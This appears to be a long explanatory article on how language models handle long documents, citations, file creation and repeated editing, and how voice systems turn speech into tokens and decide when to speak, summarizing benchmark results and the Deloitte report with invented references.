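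That comparison partly reflects a faulty answer key. Zhang changed 106 of the 1,082 entries, including 26 with plainly wrong answers and 14 that annotators had marked unanswerable although the document contained the answer. The original scoring could also reject "1358000" where the key had "1,358,000". *DocSkill* (2026) reports that human experts still outscored the best system, 61.7% to 41.0%, on a newer test whose questions require linking several pieces of evidence.

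### Passages that the model had but did not use

The worry that a model may overlook a passage in its context goes back to *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Liu and colleagues found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input and worst when it was in the middle.

Later tests made the task harder in other ways. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) recounts that models tested on RULER could use far less text than their advertised context windows allowed. Another test, NoLiMa, removed the words that the question and the passage had in common, and accuracy then fell faster as the input grew. For instance, a model cannot match words to answer "Who can't eat bread?" from a passage saying that Maria has celiac disease. Hong and colleagues found declines across 18 leading models and called the effect "context rot".

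These experiments added length and changed the content at the same time, so they could not show which of the two made performance worse. *Length Is Cheap* separates them and attributes most of the loss in retrieval to competing passages, meaning text that resembles the right passage but gives a different answer. By this account, a model should have less trouble finding the current rent when a lease is filed with 300 pages of unrelated correspondence than when it is filed with nine earlier versions of itself. With the earlier versions present, the model may accurately quote last year's rent from one of them.

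The results in *Locating Failure* fit this explanation. The researchers gave models every page needed to answer a question, then added up to 18 other pages that the search had ranked as relevant. Accuracy fell from 54.4% to 43.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 46.1% to 31.4% for Google's Gemma-3-12B. The largest drop came with the first three added pages.

Accuracy on simple questions holds up better, as it did in Ge's single-fact test. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) also found that accuracy stayed fairly stable on SQuAD, a set of lookup questions, but dropped markedly on HotpotQA, where answers combine several facts.

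Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy when the task requires long reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) put a long stretch of Shakespeare before difficult math problems. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then wrote about half as many reasoning tokens, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Mathematical text had nearly the same effect. Neither text contained a passage that could be confused with the right answer, so such confusion cannot explain every loss in accuracy. Overall, the evidence suggests that current models can reliably look up a distinctive fact in a long file, but are less reliable when they must choose between similar passages, connect several of them or reason at length about them.

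A model may also be able to find a passage but fail to apply it. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests whether a distant passage changes how a model interprets a phrase with a strong usual meaning, and separately whether the model can retrieve that passage when asked. Some models could retrieve it but kept to the usual meaning. Similarly, a model might calculate a payment deadline using the ordinary meaning of "business day" even though the contract counts Saturdays. If the user then asked how the contract defines the term, the model could answer correctly, which would make the deadline seem more trustworthy than it is.

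### Claims that the file does not support

When a document doesn't contain the answer, the model should decline to give one. Qwen3-VL-8B did so for only 45.5% of the unanswerable questions in *Locating Failure*. When instructed to reply "Not answerable" if the evidence was missing, it declined 74.6% of them, but the share of questions it could have answered but refused also rose, from 6.2% to 27.7%. Asking it to reason first raised the first figure to 85.5% and lowered the second to 19.9%. Gemma-3-12B gained little from reasoning first.

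Retrieval can make unsupported answers more likely. On the unanswerable questions in *XL-DocBench*, GPT-5.4 was right 70.6% of the time when it worked from the extracted text, but only 22.0% with a search system called MDocAgent. *XL-DocBench* attributes the drop to partly relevant pages, which make the model more likely to answer. The user then sees a specific but unsupported claim on the right subject, next to real material from the file.

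Citations are the usual remedy. In a common design, software numbers the passages it puts in the context, the model writes a passage's number after a sentence, and the interface turns that number into a link. The link may therefore lead to a real passage even when the model's claim came from somewhere else.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this by changing facts in the supplied passages. If a model still gave the original fact, it must have drawn on its training, since the passages no longer contained it. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 35 of 425 claims, about 8%, and attached a citation to all 35. It also attached citations to 96% of the claims it took from the passages, so a citation was almost no help in telling where a claim came from. These are small, older models, and leading commercial systems may do better.

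Studies of larger models also found many faulty citations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues checked the sources that seven models cited. The sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the responses, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. Those models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current error rates.

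A bad citation is often close enough to pass a quick check. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) lists errors such as a changed number, a reversed meaning, a specific finding presented as a general claim, and a source that supports only part of the sentence. In each case the cited page may be about the right subject, so a reader who opens the link and sees familiar terms could easily miss the error.

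Even an accurate citation would not have helped much with the table of costs, because the owner would have found 12,600, 3,400 and 2,500 in the cited table. More precise citations could help. Some document models, including OvisOCR3, can return the coordinates of the text they used, so that software can highlight it on the page image. The owner would then see the highlighted numbers under the heading "2024". Highlighting would not help with the missing supplier contract, because the system never found the page.

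## How models write and edit documents, and the errors they leave

Excel, Word and PowerPoint files are compressed packages of smaller files that hold the contents, the formatting and the links between them. A model usually writes a program to build such a package, rather than writing out the package itself token by token, and the program runs in a sandbox. In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a terminal it could use to make slides and spreadsheets this way.

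### One spreadsheet, step by step

Suppose the business owner with the table of yearly costs asks for a spreadsheet with a total for each year and a chart. The model writes a short Python program that uses a library for making Excel files. One line puts "Rent" in cell A2, others fill in the amounts, and another puts the formula =SUM(D2:D4) in cell D5, below the 2025 costs. The last lines add a bar chart of the totals in cells B5 to D5 and save the file.

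The sandbox runs the program and returns any messages it produces. If a misspelled name stops the program, the model reads the error message and writes a corrected version. But a program that adds up the wrong rows can run without an error message.

Some systems then open the file in an office program such as LibreOffice, which calculates the formulas and draws each sheet as an image. The model reads each image as it would any other page image. If the chart covers the totals, the model can change the line of code that positions the chart and rerun the code. The user then gets a link to the file.

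In 2025, models often skipped this inspection. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on professional tasks and found stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs and glaring formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files. The researchers then instructed the model to turn every page into an image, look at it and fix any problems. The model did such an inspection in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, but 64% of the PowerPoint files still had glaring errors. The instructions also banned a special hyphen that some computers display badly, so the inspections may not explain all of the improvement.

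Some newer models often inspect their files. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), which introduced a test of office work, reports that Claude Fable 5 viewed images an average of 21 times per task and Claude Opus 4.8 an average of 12 times. These two models also made the best-looking files. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview viewed about one image in every ten tasks, so it often submitted files without looking at them.

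### Errors in finished-looking files

An image of a spreadsheet doesn't show whether a total is a formula or a typed-in number. If the program had calculated the 2025 total itself and written 17,800 in cell D5, the sheet would look the same. If the owner later found another repair bill and raised the 2025 repairs from $700 to $1,700, a formula would give $18,800, but the typed-in total would stay at $17,800. The owner could discover this by clicking on the cell, but few people click on every total in a large workbook.

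Charts can go wrong in similar ways. If the program plots only cells B5 to C5, the chart leaves out 2025. If the program pastes the chart in as a picture, the bars keep their old heights when the owner corrects a number. The model may also type the chart's values separately from the table's, so the two can differ from the start.

A model writing a report can invent a reference, giving an author, title and year in the correct format for a book that does not exist. The program that builds the file will still put it in a footnote.

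Invented references cost the consulting firm Deloitte part of its fee in 2025. The Australian government had paid the firm's Australian branch about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalized welfare recipients. The government published the report in July. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor at his university with a book that did not exist. Rudge found other invented references, and the report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. In October, the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The government said the recommendations had not changed.

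### Rewriting a file or changing one passage

One way to make a small change to a document is to have the model write out the whole document again. The model then has to copy the unchanged text token by token, and it could get any token wrong. If it copied each token correctly 99.99% of the time, it would reproduce a 5,000-token contract without error only about 61% of the time (0.9999 to the power of 5,000). A copying error may also read naturally, such as "within 30 days" in place of "within 30 business days", and a user who asked only for a new delivery address has no particular reason to reread the payment clause.

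A targeted edit avoids this copying. The model writes a tool call with the old passage and its replacement, and ordinary software finds the old passage and swaps in the new one. The rest of the document stays identical because the model never rewrites it. If the old passage appears twice or not at all, well-designed software returns an error.

Targeted edits can change too little. A model may correct a delivery date in clause 4 but leave the old date in clause 19. Targeted edits are also less useful for tasks such as reorganizing a ledger by type of expense, which moves nearly every line.

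When models edit slides, they can make unrequested changes to the design as well as the words. In an example from *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI asked two models to update the numbers on a slide. GPT-5.5's version lacked important parts of the template, while GPT-5.6's stayed closer to the original. OpenAI chose this example to advertise the newer model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

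### Damage over twenty edits

Small losses can add up when a user hands a document to a model again and again. Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using edits that a second edit could undo. For example, they asked a model to split a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then asked it in a new session to merge the files in date order. Perfect edits would restore the original ledger, so the researchers could measure damage without writing a correct answer for every task.

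They applied ten such pairs in a row, or 20 edits, to real documents of 52 types. A separate program for each type scored how much of the original content remained. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each counted for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowered the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms did not.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
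|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the three best models lost 25% of the content, and all 19 models lost about half. Models lost more of the content in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

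Models did best on Python code. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready to work on a type of document if it scored at least 98 after 20 edits, and 17 of the 19 models met this standard for Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it for only 11 of the 52 types. Models did worse on ordinary prose, such as fiction and recipes, and on specialized documents, such as earnings statements and music notation. In a small test with pictures, the best image models scored only about 30.

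Most of the damage came from a few bad edits, although the averages suggest gradual decay. Pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points caused about 80% of the total loss. Over 20 edits, at least one such drop occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's. A user who finds the first few edits perfect therefore has little assurance about the later ones. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because nothing is missing.

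Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models tools for reading and writing files and running code. Their scores fell by a further six points on average. This result is weak evidence about targeted edits, because the models often wrote out files themselves even with these tools. GPT-5.4 used code for only 45% of its edits, and the researchers had deliberately left out tasks that a short program could finish. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that this simple setup does not represent commercial systems, which can check their work between steps.

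The same note describes the experiment as a stress test. Few people would have a model reorganize a document 20 times without looking at it. Newer models may also do better, since OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 still lost nearly 6% of the content after two edits, and a user might well ask for that many before checking.

### How finished work compares with a professional's

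GDPval compares models' finished work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their real work into 1,320 tasks. In one, an audio technician draws a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The researchers tested models on 220 of the tasks, which had taken the professionals an average of nearly seven hours each. Other experts in the same occupation ranked the model's work against the professional's without being told which was which, although they may sometimes have recognized a model's style.

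In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 did so in 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

These percentages don't show how bad the losing work was. When Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", a category for dangerous errors such as a wrong diagnosis. The requests were also more complete than those most people write. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

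Newer ratings compare models only with one another. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives models the GDPval tasks, has pairs of results judged blind, and turns the outcomes into Elo ratings, as in chess. The judge in the first version was Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points higher than another should win this share of their comparisons:

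1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points, 133 more than Gemini 4 Carbon. A lead of that size means it should win about 68% of their comparisons. Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro were within ten points of the lead, a gap smaller than the margin of error. The ratings don't measure how often a professional would have done better.

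AA-Briefcase uses messier material. Its 91 tasks belong to four projects that each last several weeks, and a model may have to search hundreds of emails, chat messages and other files to find out what a report needs. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models often missed files or delivered nothing usable, while stronger ones more often produced a complete file that overlooked a requirement, sometimes one mentioned only in the source files.

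The 3% and GPT-5.5's 84.9% can both be right, because a report can be better than a professional's and still miss one item on a long checklist. The professional's report might miss some too. But the 3% matters more to a buyer who needs every item to be right. Newer models have overtaken Fable 5. In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with an Elo rating of 1,811, but a rating does not show how many tasks the model completed without a mistake.

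Even a long checklist can miss an invented fact. Artificial Analysis therefore uses a stricter rule in its version of a legal test from the software company Harvey. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

### Whether a person will catch the errors

Companies often respond to such errors by having a person check the file. This can take a long time. In GDPval, experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work, compared with 404 minutes for a professional to do the task. If the checker redoes any work that isn't good enough, the expected time is

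*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the checking time, *H* the time to do the task by hand, and *w* the share of the model's work that is good enough. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and beat the professional 39% of the time. The total is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves only 11% of the professional's time. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the total is about 464 minutes, an hour longer than doing the task without AI.

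With a better model, checking takes up a larger share of the total time. If 80% of the work were good enough, the total would fall to about 194 minutes, and checking would take up more than half of it. A busy employee who has found no errors in the last ten files could save most of that time by not checking the eleventh. The formula also assumes that the checker finds every serious error, so it leaves out the harm from any that get through.

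Deloitte's report was published with errors that both the firm and the government had had a chance to catch. Rudge noticed the made-up book because he knew the professor's field. A checker without that knowledge would have had to look up every reference to find it.

When the sender misses errors, someone else has to deal with them. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford University published a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. Forty percent said they had received AI-generated work in the previous month that looked finished but lacked substance, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. Recipients can't always tell whether a colleague used AI, so the 40% figure may be inaccurate.

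Edits can be much quicker to check than new documents, because software can compare the old version with the new one and highlight every difference. After a targeted edit to the delivery address in a contract, the user has only a line or two to read. If the model rewrote the whole contract instead, the comparison would show that it had dropped the word "business" from the payment clause.

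## How speech enters and leaves a model

Engineers can give a language model tokens made from the sound of speech, or turn the speech into text first, as they did for ChatGPT's original voice mode. Most practical voice systems still used text in early 2026, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026).

### Three models in a chain

A chained voice system runs three models in series. A speech-to-text model transcribes the recording. A language model uses the transcript and the earlier conversation to write a reply. A text-to-speech model turns the reply into sound. The language model can be the same one that answers typed messages.

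Each model adds to the delay. In the simplest version, every model waits for the previous one to finish. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) gives rough times of 400 milliseconds for the transcript, 800 for the reply and 400 for the speech, or 1.6 seconds in all. Streaming shortens the wait by letting the text-to-speech model start on the first sentence while the language model writes the next. The user then waits 400 milliseconds for the transcript, 300 for the first sentence and 200 for the first sound, or 0.9 seconds.

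A response-time target of about one second leaves the language model little time to reason. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a voice system for patients, gives 150 to 300 milliseconds for detecting that the speaker has finished and transcribing the words, and another 100 to 200 milliseconds for producing the first sound. The language model therefore has to begin its reply within about half a second.

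People leave a gap of about 230 milliseconds between turns in conversation, on average across ten languages. Early voice systems were much slower. ChatGPT's original voice mode took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, OpenAI reported in May 2024. GPT-4o, which took in and produced sound directly, averaged 320 milliseconds and could respond in as little as 232.

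Besides being slow, the chain loses information. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 could not observe a speaker's tone, tell several speakers apart or detect background noise, and could not laugh or sing in reply. Suppose a couple is discussing a plumber's bill, and one says "pay it" while the other says "not yet". Unless the speech-to-text model labels the speakers, the language model receives "Pay it. Not yet." and may conclude that one person changed their mind. If someone sighs heavily before saying "fine, pay it", the transcript leaves out the sigh and the tone of voice.

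The later models cannot recover what the transcript leaves out, as *VoiceGiraffe* (2026) points out in a study of hour-long recordings. In some languages and dialects, the missing information can change what the words mean. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test covering more than 100 languages and dialects, found that standard transcription removed tone, stress and regional features that a model needed to interpret heavy dialects. This method also doesn't work for languages with no written form, because there is no transcript to pass on.

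### Turning sound into tokens

A digital recording is a list of samples, which are measurements of the sound wave taken thousands of times a second. A language model can in principle predict the next sample the same way it predicts the next word. In *Neural audio codecs*, an explainer from the French research lab Kyutai, Volhejn (2025) trained a small model to do this. Its context window held 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds of sound, which is shorter than most words. The model took 30 minutes to generate ten seconds of babble.

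Speech models instead use a neural audio codec, a pair of networks that compress sound and rebuild it. The encoder cuts the recording into short frames and describes each frame with a list of numbers. The decoder turns such lists back into sound. Between the two, software replaces each list with a few whole numbers, the tokens that the language model reads and writes.

To make this replacement, the software uses codebooks. A codebook is a numbered collection of typical lists, and the software can store the number of the closest entry in place of the original list. With a single codebook of manageable size, the closest entry is often a poor match. Residual vector quantization improves the match by using several codebooks, each of which describes what the previous ones left over:

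1. Find the entry in the first codebook that is closest to the encoder's list, and record its number.
2. Subtract that entry from the list. The remainder is the residual.
3. Find the entry in the next codebook that is closest to the residual, record its number, and subtract it.
4. Repeat step 3 until every codebook has supplied one number.

To reverse the process, software looks up the recorded entries, adds them together and gives the sum to the decoder. If *z* is the encoder's list, *c*ₖ the entry chosen from codebook *k*, and *r*ₖ the residual after it, then

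*r*₀ = *z*, *r*ₖ = *r*ₖ₋₁ − *c*ₖ, and *z* ≈ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ

Real encoders use long lists, but the procedure works the same way with two numbers. Suppose the encoder describes a frame as (7.3, 4.6).

| Codebook | To be described | Closest entry | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (7.3, 4.6) | (8, 4) | (−0.7, 0.6) |
| Second | (−0.7, 0.6) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.2, 0.1) |
| Third | (−0.2, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0) | (0, 0.1) |

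The three entries add up to (7.3, 4.5), which is much closer to the original than the first codebook's (8, 4). During training, software sets the entries by repeatedly moving each one toward the average of the lists closest to it.

Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, described a voice model from Kyutai and its codec, Mimi, which other developers have since adopted. Mimi's frames last 80 milliseconds, so there are 12.5 of them per second. Each of its eight codebooks has 2,048 entries. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, recording one choice takes 11 bits, and a second of speech takes

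12.5 frames × 8 codebooks × 11 bits = 1,100 bits

At the usual 16 bits per sample, the original recording's 24,000 samples a second take up 384,000 bits, about 350 times as many as the codes use. The eight codebooks have 16,384 entries in total, but choosing one entry from each gives 2,048⁸ possible combinations, about 3 × 10²⁶, far too many to list in a single codebook.

Mimi differs from the plain procedure in keeping its first codebook outside the residual chain. Kyutai trained this codebook to imitate WavLM, an existing speech model, so that the codebook's tokens would reflect what the speaker was saying. Sound quality suffered when the codebook was also the first link in the chain, so Kyutai took it out and ran the other seven beside it as a residual chain of their own. Listeners' average rating rose from 57.8 to 64.0 out of 100, and a later change in training raised it to 81.0. The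 original recordings scored 90.6.

Volhejn showed that the codebooks carry different information by keeping the first codebook's tokens from a recording and having a language model generate the rest. The resulting audio had the same words in a different voice.

### A minute of speech in the context window

Mimi produces 12.5 × 8 = 100 tokens per second, or 6,000 per minute. A transcript of English speech has three or four tokens per second, or 180 to 240 per minute. Audio therefore takes about 25 to 33 times as many tokens as a transcript of the same words. It would fill a context window of 128,000 tokens in about 21 minutes, while the same window could hold about 9 to 12 hours of transcript.

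Moshi avoids most of this growth by splitting the work between two networks. A large network runs once per frame and takes in all the tokens of the previous frame added together, so each frame occupies one position in its window instead of eight. A much smaller network then generates the new frame's tokens one after another. A minute of conversation therefore takes up only 750 positions in the large network's window, covering both speakers.

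A model that only has to understand a recording can use even fewer tokens, because it doesn't have to rebuild the sound from them. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's model takes in one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound.

| Form of one minute of speech | Tokens or positions | Time to fill a 128,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| English transcript | 180–240 | 9–12 hours |
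| Sound taken in by Qwen3.5-Omni | 375 | 5.7 hours |
| Moshi, one position per frame | 750 | 2.8 hours |
| Mimi, every token separate | 6,000 | 21 minutes |

Moshi's actual window holds only 3,000 frames, or four minutes. Because the model can listen while it speaks, it processes a frame every 80 milliseconds even when nobody is talking. Kim, Godiva and colleagues tested Moshi and four newer models of this kind on recorded conversations lasting up to an hour (*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, 2026). Three of the models kept the whole conversation and filled their windows after about 5, 11 and 17.5 minutes. Moshi and PersonaPlex, a model that Nvidia built on it, discarded the oldest frames to make room for new ones. This let them run indefinitely, but they eventually began to repeat themselves, fall silent for long stretches and produce gibberish.

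A model that forgets the start of a conversation should still be able to speak intelligibly. Kim and colleagues traced Moshi's gibberish to the loss of the stored calculations for the first position in the window. Every example in Moshi's training appears to have begun with such a position, but in a long conversation the software eventually discards it. Every test run produced gibberish when that entry was discarded, and none did when the researchers kept it and let the software discard the others as usual, though this fix does not restore what the user said ten minutes earlier.

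Commercial systems can use compaction, but shortening the conversation history takes time, and a pause is more awkward in speech than in a chat window. OpenAI's GPT‑Live shortens the history in the background, according to *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI in six months* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026). One copy of the model continues the conversation while the system prepares a second copy with the shortened history. The system then switches to the second copy without interrupting the audio.

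### Why speech models also write text

Speech-to-speech models that work with sound alone tend to have less knowledge and become incoherent sooner, so Moshi generates text alongside its speech, a method Kyutai named "Inner Monologue". For each frame, the small network produces a text token, then one token for what the voice is saying and seven for how it sounds. The words need fewer text tokens than there are frames, so about 65% of the text tokens are padding that fills the frames until the next word.

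This adds one token to the 16 that Moshi otherwise generates per frame and nearly triples the model's accuracy on spoken questions. The last column shows how Helium, the text model from which Kyutai built Moshi, scored on written versions of the questions.

| Test | Moshi without text | Moshi with text | Helium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 9.2% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| Llama Questions | 21.0% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
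| TriviaQA | 7.3% | 22.8% | 56.4% |

The text helps because Moshi learned most of its facts from writing. A text token also determines the next word before the model works out the details of the voice. The large gap that remains on TriviaQA may come partly from Moshi's training on casual conversation, since Défossez and colleagues found that the model struggled with questions several sentences long.

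Moshi writes text only for its own side of the conversation, because Kyutai did not want to depend on a separate program to transcribe the user. The same design can also do the work of the programs at either end of a chain, reading text aloud if the text runs ahead of the sound and transcribing speech if the sound runs ahead.

Alibaba's Qwen Omni models use a different arrangement called Thinker-Talker. The Thinker takes in text, images and sound, and writes the reply as text. The Talker turns the reply into speech tokens as the Thinker writes it, and a decoder turns each frame into sound immediately. This resembles the second half of a chained system, but the Talker also receives the Thinker's internal representations of the conversation. It can therefore adjust its loudness, rhythm and emotion to the user's words and voice, which a separate text-to-speech program would not receive.

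The version before Qwen3.5-Omni handled text and speech tokens on two parallel tracks. Because the same sentence has more speech tokens than text tokens, the tracks could get out of sync, and the Talker would skip words or misread numbers. Qwen3.5-Omni puts both kinds of token into one sequence and limits how far speech can get ahead of the text by never letting the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens exceed the ratio for the whole reply. If a reply has 10 text tokens and 40 speech tokens, the Talker can produce at most 12 speech tokens after the first three text tokens. Qwen Team calculated that the smaller version would take 235 milliseconds to produce its first sound and the larger one 435. With eight conversations running at once, these figures rose to 352 and 955.

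Other 2026 models have taken up both designs. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in January Nvidia published PersonaPlex's weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes an open Thinker-Talker model with only about 0.1 billion weights, whose Talker generates Mimi's tokens. *XBot-Omni* (2026), a model for robots, follows Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker and also uses its internal state to control the robot while it speaks. Separate text-to-speech programs now work similarly. The one described in *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026) generates 12.5 frames of sound tokens per second, like Moshi.

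Mixing text and speech in one sequence can weaken a model's command of language, because the sound tokens push the words far apart. *TASTE2* (2026) found that models built this way kept between 29.7% and 83.1% of their accuracy on text, and that those with more sound tokens lost more. The paper's own model attaches one list of sound features to each text token, so speech adds no length to the sequence, and it kept 98.2% of its accuracy on text.

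### Choosing between the two designs

With a chained system, a developer can read what the language model received and what it wrote in reply. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a developer guide current in November 2026, recommends the chain when developers need to be able to see or replace each stage. A bank could check the transcript of a request against its rules before the model answers, then approve the wording of the reply before it is spoken. It could also replace the speech-to-text model without changing the other stages.

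Developers can also transcribe a speech-to-speech conversation, but the transcript leaves out how the voices sound. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company ran its text filters on transcripts of both sides of a conversation. Those filters could not detect problems in the sound, such as the model imitating the user's voice, so OpenAI added a separate program to check the voice.

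The chain also lets the developer choose any language model. OpenAI's guide demonstrates the chain with GPT‑6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public text model. Training a model to handle speech can make it lose some knowledge. Moshi scored 49.7% on a written test of general knowledge on which Helium had scored 54.3%. Both are small models from 2024, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to current models, but TASTE2's results suggest that the problem persisted in 2026.

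Speech-to-speech models usually answer faster. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) compared a speech model from the Qwen family with a chain of similar size on the same hardware, using 100 spoken requests. In 90% of cases, the speech model produced its first token within about 40 milliseconds, while the chain took up to 800. The test timed the first token, not the first sound, and a chain that transcribes while the user is still talking would do better. *Conversation Coach* (2026) cites analyses in which well-optimized chains are nearly as fast as speech models and reason better. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found chains faster and cheaper, with similar accuracy, when the recording was clear and the words alone were enough to answer.

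The best reason to choose a speech-to-speech model is that it receives information a transcript leaves out, but this helps only if the model uses it. In October 2025, Volhejn reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Moshi could not tell whether a person was speaking in a high or a low voice. OpenAI had trained GPT‑4o to refuse or hedge some questions about speakers, which may account for part of ChatGPT's failure. But *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* examined the internal workings of two speech models and found that they contained information about the sound, though it had little effect on their answers. It suggests training models on the same sentence spoken in different ways, for example sincerely and sarcastically, so that they cannot get the answer from the words alone.

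## How a voice system decides when to speak and hands off harder work

Chained voice systems and early speech-to-speech models cannot start a reply until a separate turn detector signals that the user has finished speaking. A turn detector is a small model that estimates when this happens. The simplest kind waits for a fixed length of silence.

Suppose someone says "pay the plumber", pauses for 0.8 seconds, and adds "but only half for now". A detector that waits for half a second of silence ends the turn after "plumber", and the system starts arranging the full payment. A detector that waits for one second lets the user finish, but it adds a second of silence before every reply, including the answer to "what time is it?" The much larger language model can do nothing while the detector waits, as Uberti and Malkani point out in their account of OpenAI's voice system.

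In *InteractionBench*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated chain that treated half a second of silence as the end of a turn. They gave it 30 sentences, each with a 1.5-second pause in the middle, and it started replying during the pause every time. In a study they cite, people typically began speaking 151 milliseconds before the other person had finished, which a detector that waits for silence cannot do at any setting.

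Background noise causes further mistakes, as OpenAI acknowledged about ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, the speech-to-speech system that GPT‑Live replaced. Better detectors also use the tone of voice or the words themselves, since a phrase like "pay the" is unfinished. Developers judge detectors by how long the user waits and how often the system cuts the user off. Changing the silence setting improves one but worsens the other, while a better detector can improve both.

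### Listening while speaking

A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, so it needs no separate signal to start speaking. Moshi has two parallel audio streams, one for the user's voice and one for its own. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in the latest frame of both streams and generates the next frame of its own, which is often silent. If the user interrupts, Moshi receives the new words while it is still speaking and can make its next frame silent. Défossez and colleagues reported a delay of about 200 milliseconds in practice.

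Moshi therefore has 12.5 opportunities a second to start speaking, or about 19 during a 1.5-second pause. If it had a 2% chance of starting in each frame, independently of the others, it would stay quiet through only 68% of such pauses (0.98 to the power of 19). Real frames are not independent, but a model that can speak at any moment still needs a very low rate of false starts.

Full-duplex models can also produce backchannels, the short sounds such as "mm-hmm" that show a person is listening. A turn-based system can't make these at the right moment, because it has to wait for the speaker to finish.

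Test results suggest that a full-duplex model still has to guess when a turn has ended, and has to guess more often, although *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* argues that full-duplex operation makes such guessing redundant. In *Context Spanning*, Go, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare several systems on the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench, which tests pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels. Gemini Live 2.5 took 1.3 seconds to reply and spoke up in 31% of the pauses in recorded human conversations. Moshi took less than 0.3 seconds but spoke up in 98% of them. PersonaPlex, Nvidia's version of Moshi, did better on both measures, replying in 0.07 seconds and speaking up in 66% of the pauses, so training can help.

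Training a full-duplex speech model to request tool calls can also make it speak too soon. When Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, the model's average delay on Full-Duplex-Bench fell from 221 to 92 milliseconds, but the share of pauses in which it spoke rose from 53% to 68%. They suggest adding more training conversations with natural pauses.

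### How GPT‑Live keeps talking

GPT‑Live, OpenAI's full-duplex model of July 2026, chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. OpenAI has not published the model's size or internal design, but Uberti and Malkani describe the system that OpenAI built around it.

Sound travels between the user's device and the voice model on its own path. Web searches, other tool calls and record-keeping run separately, so a slow search doesn't delay the audio, where a late frame can leave an audible gap. After OpenAI rewrote the software on this path in a faster programming language, 95% of frames arrived at least as smoothly as the median frame had before. The company also cut the number of exchanges needed to set up the audio connection from six to one.

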